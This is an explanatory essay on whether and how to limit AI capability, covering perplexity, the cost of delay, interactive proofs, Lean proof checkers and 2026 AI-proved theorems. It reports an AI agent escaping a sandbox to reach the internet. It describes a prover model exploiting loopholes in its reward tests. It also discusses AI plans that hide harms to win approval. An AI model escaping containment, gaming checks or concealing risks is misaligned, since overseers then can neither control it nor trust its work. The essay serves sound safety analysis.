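OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a shared measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. If so, progress in prediction should indicate progress in the underlying intelligence.

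A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1, which multiply to 1/16, for a perplexity of 2. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

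OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), it tests its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

A model's perplexity could in principle keep improving past the human level. To predict the results in a laboratory notebook, for example, a model may have to know more about what the experiment would show than the scientist did when starting it. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens, and most tokens are routine. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one surprising single-token step. A weak model gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a strong model gives it 1 in 2. If they do equally well on the other 999, their log-perplexities differ by only $\ln(500)/1{,}000$,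 or about 0.006, so the score would barely reflect the difference between finding the proof and missing it.

Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. For example, o3 did far better on Microsoft's difficult medical cases than GPT-4o, which also dates from that period. A limit based on perplexity might have missed most of that improvement. It also wouldn't limit how long a model thinks or how many copies work together, although more of either might let a modest model solve a harder problem.

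Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1/16. If one divides the sentence into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although neither predicted the sentence better. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen. Faisal notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own scores because they can't see its code. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph results from how it took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

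Even so, perplexity has an advantage over the cap on computation that Aguirre proposes. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote on X that much of the recent acceleration in AI seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect much of this progress, which a cap on computation would miss. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

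A sudden fall in perplexity is a good reason to examine a model closely, but we can't infer from it which problems the model can solve. In response to OpenAI's graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Until someone can predict this, a regulator can't choose a score that would allow new antibiotics, for example, but rule out plans that nobody could understand.

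### What restraint has cost so far

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, and reached the internet. The company used the pause for safety and security reviews, and said it came "at a real competitive cost".

Its rival Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect the model from theft. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously called for more than 60 days.

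Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to do what it thought right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that this sometimes happens but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing.

These measures delayed companies by weeks and weakened their market position. Science as a whole doesn't seem to have slowed much, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis two months after OpenAI's pause. But the measures only delayed some progress, so they give little indication of what we would lose under a lasting limit on ability.

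Amodei and OpenAI want different kinds of restraint. Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it may become. A speed limit would delay every discovery without preventing any. OpenAI's proposal might also only delay discoveries, or it might prevent some of them if its limits never loosen enough.

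### Delayed cures

The main objection to restraint is that delay harms people. The harshest version appears in a manifesto from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Albergotti, which says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder" if someone stopped that AI from existing. By this standard, a government that spent money on roads instead of medical research would also be guilty of murder. The claim also leaves out the people a badly controlled AI might kill.

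The objection still applies without the word "murder". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a cure would save 500,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 58,000 deaths. That number would be smaller if researchers could find the cure with existing models, or if a shortage of trial patients would have delayed it anyway, but it is unlikely to be zero for every disease.

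Amodei still favours slowing down, because he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers need to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour.

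As a rough calculation, suppose a year's delay leads to ten million deaths that AI would have prevented, and losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people alive. Counting only those lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing control by more than 10 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.13 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it, expects a reduction of one percentage point and should therefore favor the delay. For someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000, even research that eliminated it would not justify waiting.

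A permanent ceiling is harder to justify, because the losses continue every year. If it led to ten million deaths a year for fifty years, it would have to reduce the risk by more than six percentage points. People might also accept a ceiling for reasons this calculation leaves out. Altman and Brockman value individual agency and freedom, and someone who shares their view might refuse to hand over control even to an AI that would save more lives.

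### Faster rivals

A second objection is that a cautious developer gives up the benefits of a powerful system without preventing the danger, because someone less careful will build it anyway. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One reply is that developers in democratic countries are far enough ahead to take some care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about this and supports bills to tighten controls on computer chips, which would slow China down. If the leader is a year ahead, a six-week delay uses up only about an eighth of the lead. The reply is weaker for competition between American companies, which may be only weeks apart.

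Relying on a lead also works only for delays. If the leader stops at a ceiling and a rival a year behind keeps going at the same pace, the rival will reach the ceiling in a year and then pass it. However long its lead, a company or country that accepts a permanent ceiling alone will eventually be overtaken if its rivals keep going. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Mowshowitz describes Pachocki as holding a similar position, that OpenAI will unilaterally stop scaling up its models if it has to but can't solve the problem alone.

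Nobody can yet enforce a shared limit on AI capability. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at an October conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders favoured some limit on how intelligent systems may become, which might amount to a ban on superhuman AI. But he writes that individual companies and countries can't impose such limits, and that the US government actively opposes them. The objection that rivals would gain an advantage is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against seeking an agreement, which would remove that advantage if inspectors could tell who was breaking it.

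### Would superintelligence solve these problems anyway?

How much we lose by limiting AI's capabilities also depends on what we would have gained without the limit. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that we have no good reason to expect superintelligence to solve humanity's major problems soon enough to justify taking substantial risks to build it. It quotes Altman's 2024 prediction that AI would fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics, and it objects to proposals to use more energy on AI now in the hope that AI will later repair the damage.

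One argument for accepting less capable systems is that nobody knows how to build a mind that is superior along every dimension of intelligence. Such a mind might also need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. On this view, a useful system would have to be more limited, able to pick out what matters to a particular human problem and ignore the rest. But today's AI has surprising weaknesses, and skill with language doesn't necessarily lead to scientific creativity or social skill.

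AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so doubts about its creativity no longer apply to mathematics. Neither proof required a mind that was superior in every way. Someone who opposes a limit on AI capability can therefore stop arguing for maximal intelligence and ask only for systems somewhat better than the ones that found these proofs.

The chapter is still right that people who expect superintelligence to end poverty or global warming rarely explain how its abilities would do so. Governments already know many ways to cut emissions but haven't adopted them, because they cost money and voters or industries object. A cheaper battery would help, but a system rated 120 might be able to design one, and even a system rated 200 would face the same political opposition. Where politics or money is the main obstacle, limiting a system's ability probably wouldn't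 hold back progress much. It would hold back progress far more in cancer research, where much of the necessary knowledge is still missing.

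## Answers people cannot find but a machine can check

A limited AI might supply some of that missing knowledge about cancer, or settle a question that no human has settled. The four positions first disagree about whether people would have to understand such an answer before they could use it safely. Altman and Brockman tie control to understanding, so they want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. Advocates of oracles and single-field systems can reply that people only need to know whether an answer is right, and that they can often check this without understanding the answer.

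Factoring a number is often much harder than checking the factors. To find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, someone who knows no clever method can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes until one works, which happens at the 23rd prime, 83. Anyone who hears the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in difficulty grows with the size of the numbers. If the two factors are primes of 300 digits each, trying primes in order could take more than $10^{297}$ divisions, while a laptop can multiply the two in a fraction of a second. Mathematicians have much better methods than trying every prime, but factoring such a number is still far harder than multiplying. The person who checks the factors doesn't need to know who found them or how.

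### Finding and checking

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by how much work they take to answer. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, the answer to "Does 8,051 have a divisor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and the evidence is the number 83, which a computer can check by division.

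The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a harder example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs of people. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups, and even 1,000 users form more than $10^{260}$ groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, meaning that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

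Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question quickly needs no evidence to check the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check. Most experts think the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

A list of 300 names proves that the group exists, but nobody knows of any short evidence that would always prove that no such group exists. Computer scientists found a way around this by letting the checker ask questions.

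### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose a friend says that two brands of cola taste different, but they taste identical to you. You can test the claim by repeatedly tossing a coin to decide which brand to pour, out of the friend's sight, and asking which it is. A friend who can't tell the difference has a one-in-two chance of guessing right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, you can be confident that the colas differ, even though you still can't taste the difference or know what it is.

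In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks unpredictable questions of a much stronger prover that it doesn't trust. A prover that tells the truth can always answer, and the checker will almost certainly catch one that lies.

The same idea works for counting. Take the formula "$x$ or $y$", where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Three of the four combinations make it true. The expression $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 for those three and 0 for the fourth, so adding it up over all four combinations gives the count. The prover says that the count is 3, and the checker tests this as follows:

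1. The checker asks for the total with $x$ left open. An honest prover answers $g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1$.
2. The checker puts in $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
3. The checker picks a random $x$ from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's answer predicts a total of 8, and the checker works out that $g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 7 + 1 = 8$.

To pass off 4 as the count, a prover would have to give a different answer in the first step, such as $2x + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so the random choice would expose the false answer with a probability of at least 100 in 101.

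The checker could have counted directly with two variables, but 100 variables have $2^{100}$ combinations. The checker still needs only about 100 rounds, each of which fixes one more variable. In larger cases, the expressions are curves that can cross several times, so the checker draws its random numbers from a bigger range.

Around 1990, Fortnow and three colleagues developed this method for problems that involve counting, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a quick checker can settle by interrogating a single prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board. It also includes every yes-or-no question that a quantum computer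 can answer efficiently (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026).

So a checker can be far weaker than the prover it questions and still catch its false claims. This works whatever the prover's motives, which matters to anyone who shares Armstrong and O'Rourke's fear that an oracle has dangerous goals. Proposals to have AI systems debate one another before a human judge build on this result.

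The theorem, though, covers only questions that someone can state in exact logical terms, and it assumes a prover of unlimited power. A real AI might learn from experience to play Hex superbly but be unable to work out the enormous totals the checker requires, so it could give the right answer without being able to prove it.

### What rests on P ≠ NP

Checking these answers is easy whether or not P equals NP. Multiplying 83 by 97 would be just as easy if someone discovered a fast way to factor. No one has proved that finding the answers will always be harder than checking them.

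If P equals NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems is fast enough to use, computers can find almost any answer they can check. That includes a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). A single search program that takes no initiative could then do much of the work that people now build broad AI systems to do. Fortnow would like to live in that world. He thinks such an algorithm would help cure diseases without the worry that language models "might rise up against us", though it would also break most of today's cryptography.

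If P does not equal NP, there are problems on which no system can be both quick and always right as the cases get larger. Broader abilities and more freedom to act wouldn't change that, so we wouldn't lose a quick and always correct method for these problems by limiting an AI.

It is less clear what either answer would mean in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run. P could also differ from NP while existing programs work well on the cases people care about.

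In October 2026, AI overturned a stronger belief about the gap, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP problem in which the task is to decide whether some way of setting $n$ variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions that each mention three variables. The hypothesis is that every method needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. If $c$ were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

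OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose time, apart from less important factors, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The number of extra variables that doubles the work now grows with the problem, but very slowly. Even without the $\log\log n$ term, which makes things worse, the problem would have to grow from 1,000 variables to a trillion to halve the exponent per variable. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods engineers already use.

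According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result doesn't make 3-SAT easy or settle P versus NP. It also doesn't help with the shortest-tour problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables, so the best methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis was true. Those conclusions lose their support, although they may still be right for other reasons.

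The refutation is mostly a reason for caution in the dispute about limits. Experts had built a large body of work on the assumption that finding an answer must be exponentially harder than checking one in this case, and they were wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a later AI result raised it to 96%. Fortnow hasn't wavered, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One of his readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and the events of autumn 2026 give that objection some support.

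### How a proof checker works

A proof checker does for theorems what multiplication does for factors. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each line follows from the axioms, from earlier lines or from theorems it has already accepted. Take the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number:

1. A number is even if it is twice some whole number.
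2. So the two numbers are $2m$ and $2n$, for some whole numbers $m$ and $n$.
3. Their sum is $2m + 2n$, which equals $2(m + n)$.
4. Since $m + n$ is a whole number, the sum is even.

The program checks the third line against the rule for taking out a common factor, the fourth against the definition of "even", and so on. If one line doesn't follow, it rejects the proof. The check doesn't depend on why anyone would care about even numbers.

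A proof checker's verdict depends only on the text of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a schoolchild or an AI hostile to people wrote it. The source doesn't have to be reliable either. If each of an AI's attempts has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a valid proof, then 5,000 attempts will include at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker will identify it.

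Machine checking also helps with oracles that may give people only short answers. People can write down the theorem themselves, send a proof of any length from the AI straight to the checker, and read only the one-bit verdict. If the checker accepts the proof, they know the theorem holds, and the AI has had no chance to persuade them of anything. The checker must then be secure against anything the AI puts in the proof.

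For most of their history, proof checkers were too laborious for everyday mathematics. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay proposed mathematical software as a modest, well-understood kind of oracle. They noted that writing a formal proof was often harder than the most rigorous work on paper, because everything has to start from the axioms. The difficulty lies in steps that people skip. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a Computational Complexity post, discusses a well-known short proof that relies on the fact that a computer can quickly combine a few simple operations. The author had left this fact out of an earlier account because it seemed too obvious, but found it very complicated to formalise in Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a much harder result of the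 same type. AI has removed most of the labour, which has made proof checkers useful for problems that people could not solve.

### Four results from late 2026

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008, concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on inputs with no special pattern. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, explains it with a dial wired to a row of on-off switches. Suppose four switches $x_1$ to $x_4$ produce the reading

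$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

The influence of a switch is the average squared change in the reading when someone flips it. Flipping $x_4$ always moves the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ moves the reading by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is on, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture is that if the reading varies noticeably and the formula isn't too complicated, at least one switch has a substantial influence, however many switches there are. The chance that a quantum computer will answer "yes" behaves like this reading, with the input bits as the switches. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can look at the influential bits one by one until the rest hardly matter, and predict the quantum computer's answer without reading many more bits.

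PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case then read the argument and wrote a shorter exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture when he announced it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He believed the proof because Lean had accepted it and other experts had understood it.

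The proof that VP ≠ VNP followed on 23 November. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with 20 rows, each has more than two billion billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant and suspected that the permanent had none. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's paper shows that if a method for the permanent uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps it needs outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can also use other operations.

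An internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, also with a formal version. No mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's whole proof by hand, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. But experts could already describe its outline. Fortnow and Aaronson both noted within a day or so that the proof ends with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

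Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, a five-page paper posted on 2 December, is much shorter. When a globe turns about its axis, every point on the axis stays there, so the turn maps that line into itself. The problem asks whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. A Claude model constructed a transformation that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version. People could follow the answer almost at once, although they had failed to find it for decades.

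In the fourth case, people found the proof and machines checked it. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists had understood the parts of the proof for years without catching these errors.

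### Beyond finding and beyond understanding

People who call a problem beyond human ability often don't distinguish between answers no one has found and answers no one could understand. People had not found the invariant subspace counterexample or the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but they can understand both. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof with some more years of work. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was hard to follow in its original form, but two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler versions within days.

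Other results are closer to the second group, at least for now. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this result for years, called one of the proof's central constructions "alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Some of the difficulty was just bad writing, and Fortnow got a clearer version by asking Claude for one.

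Nobody knows whether the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a short explanation. Its length doesn't rule one out, because formal proofs are usually far longer than the arguments they encode.

Checking without understanding is not new, either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult proof as a student in 1985 until he felt sure of every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague found a different proof. He has never fully understood some of the famous theorems in his field, and for those he trusts the authors and others who have read the proofs.

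People who only check a proof lose the ideas in it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, argues that mathematicians want a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis mainly for its ideas, which they hope to use elsewhere. A correct proof that nobody can follow would be useful, but less valuable. Losing the ideas is a loss for mathematics but not for safety, because a theorem is just as true whether or not the people relying on it know why.

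The loss may also grow as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if current trends continue, the computing cost of a given piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Human readers can't keep up with a rapidly growing number of proofs, but checkers can, because they run on the same cheaper computers.

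### What a checker can miss

A checker confirms the statement someone wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a pump never takes more water than a tank holds, and writes the condition as "the level minus the withdrawal is never below zero". In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The condition is therefore true even when the pump takes more water than the tank holds, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it.

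Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats this as the main worry about AI's formal proofs. The same problem arises for single steps. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system that uses Lean to assess ordinary written proofs, warns that a formal proof counts as evidence only if its statement matches the original claim. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen add that a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the readable paper beside it is right. If the two differ, mathematicians could learn a false argument for a true theorem from the paper.

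To guard against most of this, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, so experts can examine them closely. This is harder in newer subjects, where the definitions alone may fill many pages and an AI may have written them.

Checkers also have bugs. Their designers try to keep the part that finally accepts or rejects a proof small enough for people to inspect, and users can run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote. Both steps help, although the two checkers may share a mistake. According to the same blog post, Lean has a good record so far, but we should expect people to find and fix some bugs in it.

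A bug in a checker matters more when a capable system is searching for ways to pass. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards in training for proofs that passed a set of automatic tests its developers had built around Lean. The tests ran Lean and confirmed that the theorem itself had not changed, but they left loopholes by letting the model edit everything around the theorem, and the model learned to exploit them. The developers noticed, wrote a stricter test and resumed training from an earlier point. On 1,024 training problems, 98% of the cheating model's proofs had passed the basic Lean test, compared with 70% for the model trained with the stricter test.

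So the source of a proof does matter unless the checker is perfect. A mathematician who makes honest mistakes will hardly ever hit on a flaw in the checker by accident, but a system that is rewarded for passing may find the flaw and use it every time. The stronger and less trustworthy the AI, the better the checker has to be. Still, people can spend years removing flaws from one small program, which is much easier than establishing what goals a huge neural network has learned.

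### Programs that come with proofs

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that programs are correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, too many to try, but a proof can show that the program gives the right sum for all of them.

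Machine-checked proofs used to take so much work that they were restricted to software and hardware where mistakes are very expensive. In 2017, Sarma and Hay described such critical systems as the main use of proof checkers. The best-known example, the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years. AI has reduced the work here too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first.

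Programs that come with proofs are perhaps more important to the dispute about limits than the theorems are. An AI with no internet access and no permission to install anything could write a program and a proof that it does what people specified. Once a machine had checked the proof, people could run the program without trusting the AI or understanding the code, provided they had correctly stated what the program must do.

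A checker can confirm only the requirements it is given. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list is in order. The person also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write down what counts as a good result for a program that gives medical advice or translates poetry, so a checker has nothing to confirm.

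Many of the published proofs are also narrow. One guarantee in Anthropic's project is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The guarantee rules out a common and dangerous fault, but it does not show whether the programs do anything useful.

Even a complete specification describes the world only as its writers understand it. A proof could show that the software controlling a power grid will never overload a cable, given a list of the cables and how much current each can carry. If a cable has corroded since someone made the list, it may burn out even though the proof is valid.

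## Answers that no quick check can confirm

When an AI proposes a cancer treatment or a pension reform, a proof checker can't determine whether the proposal is good. People have to judge it themselves, or try it and see what happens. This matters a great deal for systems that only give advice, because advice is useless to someone who can't tell whether to take it. People face the same difficulty with an AI that acts freely if they want to approve its plans first.

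### Judging a plan that people could not have made

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no AI's plan for a "pivotal act" is "humanly checkable" before someone carries it out. A pivotal act is an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He reasons that if people can't perform such an act today, the AI's plan must rely on something they don't know, so they can't foresee all its effects. They could do so only if the AI were much weaker than people in that field.

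He compares the problem to showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know. If they managed to build one, they could feel the cold air, but that wouldn't reveal any harm that takes decades to appear. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 understood very well how a refrigerator works, but nobody realised until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

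Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, and people could judge these one at a time.

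John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers ordinary things in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and fridge. He expects that if he researched almost any of them thoroughly, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Wentworth expects people who delegate research to AI to get work with similar flaws, because they won't know what to look for.

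All three arguments apply to a plan to end malaria with a gene drive, an engineered gene that mosquitoes pass on to nearly all their offspring instead of half. Suppose an AI has designed one that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite, using a fact about their immune systems that no biologist knew. If the engineered version starts as 1% of the copies of that gene in a population and doesn't harm the insects, it can make up more than 99% after nine generations, in less than a year, and nobody could easily recall it.

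Yudkowsky is right that biologists couldn't foresee everything this gene would do, but Christiano could answer that they don't need to. Designing the gene might take a team of geneticists many years, but they could watch it spread through a cage of mosquitoes in months. Wentworth worries about the test they don't think to run. For example, the few parasites that survive in the altered mosquitoes might cause a more severe disease in people. Watching caged mosquitoes wouldn't reveal that, and an AI that developers have rewarded for getting plans approved would have no incentive to mention it.

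So the dispute depends partly on whether people can try a plan on a small scale and stop if it goes wrong. They can do this with an air conditioner for most purposes, but not with a gene drive. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a shopper only needs a fridge to be worth its price, and can live with flaws that a month of research would have revealed. That is a good argument for delegating a lot of ordinary research to AI, but it doesn't apply to a product whose hidden flaw could spread across a continent.

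Checking a computer program can be harder than writing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A customer can get around this by asking for a program that obviously stops and rejecting anything unclear. People could likewise accept only the AI plans they find easy to judge. This is safer, but it restricts what the AI can usefully produce, because people would have to reject even the best malaria plan if nobody could judge it.

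The value of a review also depends on who wrote the plans. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good plans and only 5% of bad ones. If half of 1,000 plans are good, the reviewers approve 450 good plans and 25 bad ones, so 95% of what they approve is good. If only ten of the 1,000 are good, they approve nine good plans and about 50 bad ones. An AI that has learned to write convincing plans may get far more than 5% of its bad ones approved. Christiano's experience comes mostly from research where people were trying to produce something good, so it may be a poor guide to reviewing an AI that is trying to get bad plans approved.

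*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's list on LessWrong, supports Christiano's view. Its author reports that AI systems had become much better at security research by April 2026, but that the author could have understood almost everything the systems did if they had explained their work along the way. A commenter replied that a sufficiently advanced design might be understandable in principle but take people months or years to study, which could be more time than they have. Security research is also a favourable example for Christiano because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, while pension reforms and peace plans can't be tested this way.

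### Waiting for a trial

Medicine handles this problem by first trying a treatment on a limited number of people. Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long that takes even when AI has sped up the earlier work. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. Drugs aimed at earlier targets had failed in patients. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, AI picked out a protein called TNIK as a new target and helped design a molecule to block it. Going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months.

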